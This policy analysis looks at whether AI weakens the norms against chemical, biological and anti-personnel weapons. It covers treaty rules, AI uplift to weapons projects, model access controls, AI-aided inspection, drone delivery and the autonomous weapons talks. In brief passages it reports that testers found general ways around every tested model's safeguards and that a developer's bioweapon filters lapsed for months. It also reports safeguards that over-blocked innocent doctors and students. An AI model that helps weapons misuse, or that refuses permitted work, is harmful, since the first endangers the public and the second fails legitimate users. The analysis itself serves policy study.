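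Anthropic also believes that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups, which suggests that even capable states could gain from AI. Still, the company judges that its models could not replace the experts who develop novel weapons, and no published assessment claims that AI has yet given a state a weapon it wanted and could not otherwise make. For now, AI-assisted design seems to erode restraint among states modestly, and less than the weak punishment for chemical weapons use in Syria and Ukraine does.

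### Chemicals on no list

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon by its purpose, because its negotiators did not want anyone to evade the ban by inventing a new chemical. Under this rule, called the general purpose criterion, any toxic chemical counts, whatever its origin, unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds types and quantities that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, medicine, protection against chemical weapons and policing. The convention therefore already bans the use as a weapon of any new toxic chemical that software proposes.

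The convention's three lists of chemicals, called schedules, determine which substances states must declare in most detail and which sites inspectors examine most closely. Chlorine is on none of these lists, but the criterion still covers it. The biological convention has a similar rule covering any biological agent or toxin of a type or in a quantity that has no protective or other peaceful justification.

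The legal ban is therefore worded about as broadly as it can be, and it still applies when AI is used. Its weakness is enforcement, because inspectors cannot observe a state's purpose directly and must infer it from what the state holds and how much. A state would struggle to explain why it holds tonnes of a toxic substance with no commercial use. But a design stored on a computer has no quantity, and a government can say it was preparing its defences.

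A state that uses AI to search for toxic chemicals could say it is preparing its defences, and that would often be true. The OPCW's specialists recommended that the organisation explore using AI to map chemicals related to known weapons, so that it can prepare for future threats. If inspectors have good reasons to run such searches, a search alone can't prove that a state is developing weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans developing chemical weapons but doesn't define when research becomes development, and AI increases how much work scientists can do before they make any chemicals.

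Routine checking also largely follows the lists. Inspectors visit some plants that make only unlisted chemicals, but a state would not declare a secret new agent. A challenge inspection could reach the site, but no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years. Members can add a chemical to the lists once they know about it, but they added the Novichok agents more than a year after one was used in an attack.

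The permitted purposes also leave room for argument, since a government could present a new chemical as a humane tool for its police. In 2021 the OPCW's members largely ruled this out for aerosols that act on the central nervous system, but not for every chemical that software might propose. If Allison and colleagues are right about how Americans see tear gas, describing a chemical as a police tool might also soften the public's reaction. The general purpose criterion depends on governments being outraged enough to enforce it.

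### Small groups and access controls

The Chemical Weapons Convention binds governments, which must make its prohibitions part of their criminal law. A group that plans mass murder has already decided to ignore the law, and it has no diplomats for other countries to expel. The Islamic State used mustard gas in 2015. In 1995, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people. Although the cult had money and trained scientists, it killed far fewer people than it might have.

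For groups like these, ability matters more than stigma, and help with one task is not the same as help with the whole project. As a made-up example, suppose a project has four stages and a group has a 10 per cent chance of getting through each.

| Help from AI (invented numbers) | Chance of getting through all four stages |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 |
| Five times the chance at one stage | 1 in 2,000 |
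| Twice the chance at every stage | 1 in 625 |

A fivefold gain on one task, about what AISI measured, still leaves a weapons project very unlikely to succeed. Smaller gains at every stage would help more. Much remains difficult after design and planning, and written tests tend to show larger gains than laboratory tests. But these reasons for doubt weaken as models become useful for more of the work, which is presumably why Anthropic treats its recent models as able to help a beginner with a known weapon. The number of people who try also matters, and more than a billion people now use AI.

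Controls on who can use a model, and for what, therefore matter more here than the taboo does. Anthropic sells the same underlying model in two versions. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. When Fable's safeguards detect a risky question, a less capable model answers instead. These switches annoyed doctors, students and researchers with innocent questions, so in August 2026 the company changed the system, cutting biology-related switches by about 85 per cent in its tests.

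Anthropic acknowledges that harmful intent can look like ordinary research. The company has the same difficulty as the convention's inspectors, because whether an activity is acceptable depends on its purpose, which an outsider can't see. Checking a customer's identity and employer gives some evidence of that purpose, as a declared factory gives some evidence of a state's.

By late 2025, AISI's testers had found a general way around the safeguards of every AI system they had tested. In tests on biological misuse, however, this took about 40 times as much expert effort for one leading model as for another released six months earlier. AISI cautions that progress varies greatly between companies and between types of request. A company can also neglect its own controls. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a lapse that Anthropic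 disclosed in August 2026. Its filters against biological weapons did not run on chats with its contractors from May 2025 until April 2026. Contractors are a smaller group than the public and better known to the company, which limits the danger, but the gap lasted eleven months.

Some people try to misuse AI systems. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) lists biological misuse as one of seven kinds of activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. These cases can't show how many others the company missed.

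Access controls are weakest for models that people can download and run themselves, because the developer cannot see or refuse their requests. Specialised biological tools are a particular gap. According to the experts' *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 23 per cent of the highest-performing biological AI tools have potential for misuse, and only 3 per cent of 375 such tools have any safeguards (cited in Fattahi, 2026, a briefing with the same title).

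Developers can leave dangerous material out of the data used to train a downloadable model. AISI tested this on protein models in October 2026 and found it effective, though the protection may not last if someone trains the model further. On the same day, it published a test of whether AI coding agents can re-create biological tools from a published paper. If they can, restricting access to those tools offers less protection.

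The norm still influences small groups to some extent, through other people. Chemical suppliers turn away suspicious customers, scientists report colleagues, and AI companies accept lost business and irritated users to avoid helping anyone make these weapons. They do so partly because governments would punish them otherwise and partly because they share the revulsion. If governments came to treat chemical weapons as ordinary, companies would have less reason to make these sacrifices.

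### AI for detection, verification and defence

Governments have noticed that AI can help inspectors as well as attackers. The Republic of Korea's *Agenda Item 21* (2025), a statement to the convention's yearly conference, refers to the "dual nature of AI". Most of the 16 recommendations by the OPCW's specialists concern using AI or preparing to use it.

Their most developed proposal concerns declarations, the reports in which states list relevant chemicals and sites. These arrive in several languages, and computers cannot search many of the older ones. An AI system would convert and translate them, extract the data and store it with a record of every change, while experts checked and approved each entry. Inspectors could then look for inconsistencies between years or countries. The specialists also suggested using AI to analyse satellite images before a mission, to recognise chemicals from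 laboratory measurements and from several sensors at once, and to create realistic training exercises.

Predicting how an unfamiliar chemical would register on an instrument could be particularly valuable because it would let laboratories prepare for substances that nobody has yet used. This would reduce the advantage an attacker gains by using a new chemical. The specialists want the OPCW to work on this with its partner laboratories and to have companies' performance claims independently checked.

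Automation could also make inspectors' work harder. Some laboratories already let customers run experiments remotely with little human labour. The OPCW's specialists warn that wider use of such laboratories could change the traditional signs of a weapons programme, such as the people it employs and what they know. They recommend that the organisation work with its member states to list warning signs of AI misuse. They also expect their findings to become outdated quickly and ask for continued monitoring.

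Most of this is advice, and the OPCW would first have to hire data scientists and software engineers and build secure computer systems. AI would improve the parts of the system that already work fairly well. Laboratories had little trouble identifying the tear gas in Ukraine, and better software would not have made governments more willing to punish Russia for using it. Inspectors and demolition teams also need money, but Koblentz reported in *Chemical Security Is National Security* (October 2026) that the United States had halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

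AI can also strengthen defence by speeding up the development of medicines, vaccines and detectors, and every improvement lowers the military utility of chemical and biological weapons. But well-equipped armies will benefit first, and they were already the least attractive targets. The Syrian families who were gassed while sheltering from bombs in their cellars had no masks, and a better antidote would not have reached them in time.

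The mismatch is greatest in biology, where AISI found the models furthest ahead of human experts. AI could make the chemical convention's inspectors, laboratories and decades of declarations more useful. The biological convention has no inspectors and only patchy yearly reports, so AI could do much less to strengthen it.

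## Autonomous and AI-guided delivery

Better delivery can make a banned weapon more useful even if the weapon itself doesn't change. In Ukraine, cheap drones drop tear gas and lay mines, and some weapons can now find and attack a target on their own. Policy analysts disagree about the effect. Some expect better delivery to bring banned weapons back, because precision makes a weapon look less cruel and distance makes its user harder to blame. Others expect armies to lose interest in banned weapons because accurate lawful drones will do the same jobs.

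### Precision and care for civilians

A drone can place a mine on an exact spot on a path, but the mine still detonates under whoever steps on it. Gas likewise affects whoever is in the cloud. Accurate delivery therefore doesn't answer the main objection to either weapon, which is that it can harm civilians as well as soldiers.

Precise guidance doesn't ensure that the user spares civilians. Human Rights Watch's *Russia uses drones to target civilians in alarming development* (2025) describes how a drone followed Anastasia Pavlenko for nearly 300 metres as she cycled to an appointment, then dropped a munition that wounded her in the neck, leg and rib. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, says pilots of first-person-view drones should be better able to spare civilians because they watch the target through a live camera. Yet Russian pilots hit obvious civilians so often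 that people call the practice a "human safari". A United Nations inquiry found that it amounted to war crimes and crimes against humanity. Ukraine made close to three million of these drones in 2025 and Russia around two million, but Russian forces attack civilians with them significantly more often, probably because of differences in what commanders order or tolerate.

There is little sign so far that governments use precision to excuse banned weapons. Russia denies using tear gas, and the governments that left the mine treaty cited the Russian threat. The American survey by Allison and colleagues suggests that the excuse would work better for cluster munitions than for gas.

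### Blame

In Ukraine, remote delivery has often exposed attackers, even though it ought to help them stay anonymous, because drones film their attacks and soldiers publish the footage. Just Security, an American legal website, describes a photo on a Russian military-affiliated Telegram channel of four anti-personnel mines attached to a commercial drone. The caption reads, "Today someone's legs will get shorter." Whoever posted it was not worried about being identified. If armies stopped publishing such images, investigators would have much less evidence.

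Autonomous weapons raise a different problem, because everyone may know whose drone it was but not whether anyone intended the strike. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) warns that operators find AI targeting hard to understand or audit. A government could admit the drone was its own and blame the software for the strike.

That excuse could reverse the result of the earlier decision rule, in which the weapon's military utility was 40 and the expected retaliation, condemnation abroad and disquiet at home totaled 52. If other governments half believe the excuse, expected retaliation might fall from 32 to 16 and expected condemnation from 16 to 8. With disquiet at home still at 4, the total would be 28, and the army would use the weapon.

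A commander could blame software for whom a drone hit, but not for the gas it carried, because a person had to load it. The excuse would therefore protect a commander who had killed civilians with an ordinary explosive much better than one who had used a banned weapon. A group of government experts on autonomous weapons has also rejected the excuse in principle, provisionally agreeing in GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) that responsibility and accountability "cannot be transferred to machines".

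### Swarms as weapons of mass destruction

In 2020 the American analyst Zachary Kallenborn argued that large armed drone swarms should count as weapons of mass destruction if they choose their targets without human help. Such swarms could kill a great many people, and they can't reliably distinguish civilians from soldiers. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has made the related argument that weapons that need no operator let a small group launch as many as it can afford.

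The United Nations' 1948 definition of weapons of mass destruction covers atomic, radioactive, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, along with any future weapon of comparable destructive effect. A large enough swarm might qualify on the number of deaths alone, but so might a fleet of bombers, and the 1945 fire raid on Tokyo is not usually classed as an attack with weapons of mass destruction. Russell's point about scale is a better reason to treat swarms differently, since a few people could launch a swarm, while the Tokyo raid needed hundreds of aircraft and thousands of people.

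Drone swarms would be hard to classify as weapons of mass destruction. Ten drones may run the same software as ten thousand, so any threshold would be arbitrary, and inspectors could not tell from one drone whether a swarm exceeded it. Using the label loosely might also weaken the older taboos. If governments applied it whenever a few dozen drones flew together, it would be taken less seriously when applied to chemical and biological weapons.

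In 2018, Kallenborn and Philipp Bleek had raised a narrower concern, that swarms could make chemical and biological weapons more attractive to states by improving their delivery. They also expected swarms to help defenders. The Chemical Weapons Convention already bans toxic chemicals as weapons, whatever carries them. But the frequent, small-scale use of tear gas by drone in Ukraine suggests how such a ban can erode.

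### Drones in place of banned weapons

The hope that new technology could replace anti-personnel mines is older than the current drones. The US National Academies report *Alternative Technologies to Replace Antipersonnel Landmines* (2001) predicted that after 2006 new systems could outperform mines and still comply with the mine treaty. The idea was to separate the sensor that detects an enemy from the weapon that attacks him. Humanity & Inclusion, a charity that works with mine victims, now recommends much the same approach, using ground sensors, drones, and gun positions that fire only when a person authorises it.

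In *Do anti-personnel mines still have military utility in modern warfare?*, Red Cross specialists Tollefsen and Evans (2025) make the fullest case against the mines' military value. They argue that drones and radar can now watch ground that armies once had to mine, and that commanders can redirect precise weapons as the battle moves. Better clearing equipment also gets attackers through minefields faster. Because of how troops deploy it, a new German anti-vehicle mine, the PARM NextGen, doesn't need anti-personnel mines to protect it. Mines can also injure the army that lays them. One 11-kilometre Australian minefield in Vietnam killed 55 Australian soldiers and wounded about 250, around a tenth of the country's casualties in that war.

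Tollefsen and Evans's evidence from Ukraine is weaker. They cite Russian and Norwegian studies of the war's first 1,000 days, which offer no significant evidence that anti-personnel mines gave a measurable advantage. They also say such reports rarely separate anti-personnel from anti-vehicle mines, so the studies could easily have missed an advantage.

Tollefsen and Evans's cost comparison is weaker still. They compare an American artillery shell that scatters mines, at about $13,500 in today's money, with commercial surveillance systems at around $2,000. But a camera cannot stop anyone by itself, and ordinary mines are far cheaper than that shell. Zaghloul (2026), in *Finland's Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push*, reports that Finland has set aside about €100 million for its million mines, or about €100 each. Tollefsen and Evans's argument is stronger when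 they add the price of clearing the land afterwards.

*The Disarmament Treaties Prohibiting Anti-Personnel Mines and Cluster Munitions* (2025), by the lawyer Stuart Casey-Maslen and published by the Lieber Institute, defends the bans while accepting that both weapons have real tactical value. Casey-Maslen argues that states gave them up anyway because of what they do to civilians. This defence is stronger than one that calls the weapons useless, since it would hold even if mines were shown to work. He also doubts that mines laid only along a border would do much to slow an invader.

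The success of Russian drones that land beside a road and wait for a vehicle is the best sign that a lawful drone can do a mine's job. Trench Art's *Russia's Best Drones Lie in Wait Beside the Road* calls the tactic a major factor in Ukraine's defeat in Russia's Kursk region. Some carry solar panels so that they can wait longer, and Small Wars Journal's *Solar-powered ambush drones can wait for targets like land mines* (2025) repeats a description of them as a new type of land mine. Militarnyi's *Ambush Revealed* reports that Ukrainian soldiers call the drones "those who wait" and send their own drones to find and destroy them.

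Yet the two armies with millions of drones both still use banned mines and cluster munitions. Perhaps they would have used even more without drones, but nobody has the figures to check.

Drones and banned weapons can work together, since mines and tear gas can both leave soldiers exposed to drone attack. In such cases, a better drone makes the banned weapon more valuable. Mines also keep working in fog or when the enemy jams the drones' signals. The argument that drones can replace banned weapons is most convincing for watching roads and open ground, where a drone alone is enough, and least convincing for trenches.

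Lawful substitutes for banned weapons don't necessarily spare civilians either. Kyiv Post's *Civilians, Rescuers Hunted* carries a Ukrainian military account of Russian troops who struck a civilian on a road and then left a drone waiting to attack the rescuers.

### What counts as a mine

The Mine Ban Treaty defines an anti-personnel mine as one "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person" that will injure or kill. A mine is a munition designed to be placed under, on or near the ground, as ICRC (2019) explains in a paper on improvised mines. The text doesn't mention software, so whether a device counts depends on whether it was designed to be placed on or near the ground and whether a person's presence sets it off.

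#### A mine that an operator fires

When someone touches a tripwire of the American Spider system, the system signals a soldier at a laptop, who decides whether to fire. Because the soldier sets off the explosion, the Mine Ban Treaty doesn't prohibit Spider. C4ISRNET's *New Spider munition upgrades keep humans in the loop* (2018) accepts the US Army's claim that Spider is not a landmine, but only if a human stays in control and soldiers collect the devices afterwards.

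Defense Industry Daily's *Along Came A Spider* describes a "battle override" mode that let the tripwires fire the Spider directly. A Spider with that mode would almost certainly break the treaty even if nobody switched the mode on, because the treaty bans possessing mines designed to work that way. The Army has since removed the mode.

Human control can also provide little protection. Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog's *The Ottawa Treaty on Landmines* notes that an operator often can't tell whether the people approaching are enemies. If a soldier fired at every signal without checking, Spider would be as dangerous as a mine. The mine treaty would still not apply, but the soldier would have a general duty to distinguish civilians from combatants.

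Firing a mine remotely is different from delivering it remotely. A mine that a drone drops on a road is still set off by its victim, so the ban covers it.

#### A mine whose software selects the target

The Mine Ban Treaty would prohibit a mine that used a camera and software to fire at soldiers and ignore children, because soldiers are people and their presence would set it off. The ban would apply even if a manufacturer argued that the software, rather than the victim, makes the decision. The treaty's term "proximity" already covers mines that sense someone without being touched, and a camera with software is a more advanced sensor that does the same thing.

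The answer changes if the software reacts only to vehicles. Sauer (2024), in *An Ethical Mine Field?*, imagines an AI version of PARM, a German mine that fires at the side of a passing tank. The original senses pressure on a cable and might mistake a heavy civilian lorry for a tank. The AI version would fire only at something whose weight, appearance, sound and heat matched a particular Russian tank, and soldiers could switch it off remotely. Sauer argues that these changes would make the mine more lawful.

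That seems right for tanks, provided the software is reliable. Sauer asks whether the standard should be one false alarm in a million or one in ten million. If 10,000 mines each registered 100 civilian vehicles, the looser standard would allow about one mistaken explosion and the stricter one a tenth of that. An enemy who learned to fool the sensors could make both figures meaningless. The argument doesn't extend to people, because weight and engine noise can't be used to tell a soldier from a farmer.

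#### A drone that waits on the ground

Treaty members have not ruled on whether the ban covers drones that wait in ambush, so the answer depends on the treaty's text. The ban does not apply if a pilot decides when to launch the drone, as seems to happen in most of the ambushes that Ukrainian soldiers describe.

If software launched the drone at the first person to walk past, the ban should apply. The drone's flight to its victim is a weak ground for an exemption on its own, because some ordinary mines jump into the air before they explode, and PARM hits its target from a distance. If the software launched the drone only at vehicles, the drone would be in the same position as an anti-vehicle mine.

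The hardest case to classify is a drone lying on the ground with a live charge, and someone who finds one on a path at night can't tell whether it is a mine or unexploded ordnance. NV's *Ukraine faces Russia’s new mine-laying drone strategy* (2025) reports that a Ukrainian unit published a video in June 2025 of its buggy hitting a Russian drone on a road, which then exploded. The soldiers took it for a mine. If Russian troops had fitted the drone to explode on contact, it could fairly be called a mine, and it would be an anti-personnel mine if a footstep could set it off. If the drone had failed and come down with a live charge, it was unexploded ordnance, because nobody had designed it for a victim to set off.

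### Talks on autonomous weapons

The experts' draft describes an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. Sauer notes that a tripwire mine does not select targets, so it probably is not an autonomous weapon. A mine that recognised soldiers would be both a mine and an autonomous weapon. Its makers might prefer to call it an autonomous weapon because no treaty deals specifically with those, but members of the mine treaty would still be bound by the ban.

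Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which also contains the ban on blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus. The expert group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, and the parties met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November to decide what to do next. By the middle of that week, 98 states wanted binding rules, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The Reuters report *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (Farge, 2026) lists the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents.

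Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traces how the proposal shrank.

| Stage of the conference | What the text offered |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | A "framework protocol", mainly restating existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
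| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of prohibitions. The parties gave themselves two years and did not decide whether the result will be binding. The Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called this a significant achievement, while a diplomat from a country that wanted a treaty told Farge it was "disappointing but could have been much worse". Løvold, who favours a treaty, regards the outcome as a failure. The stronger wording would not have guaranteed a treaty, since any party could still have blocked the final text.

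Some observers now want to negotiate outside the CCW. Campaigners against mines and cluster munitions did that after the CCW failed to ban those weapons, and they got strong treaties that Russia and the United States never joined. Those two countries would probably stay out of a treaty on autonomous weapons too.

It would also need a clear line. Sauer thinks a blanket ban is impossible because autonomy is a function that many weapons share, including air defences that have used it for decades. The experts' draft would require "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which armies could interpret in very different ways. ICRC (2026) proposes a simpler approach that would ban autonomous weapons that target people and restrict the others to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. This is close to the line in the mine treaty, which bans mines that people set off and permits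 those meant for vehicles.

The Red Cross proposal would matter most to states outside the mine treaty, because the treaty already bars its members from building mines that use software to find soldiers. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states, which have left the treaty, could now build such mines, as Russia and the United States always could, subject to the older rules on self-destruction and record-keeping.
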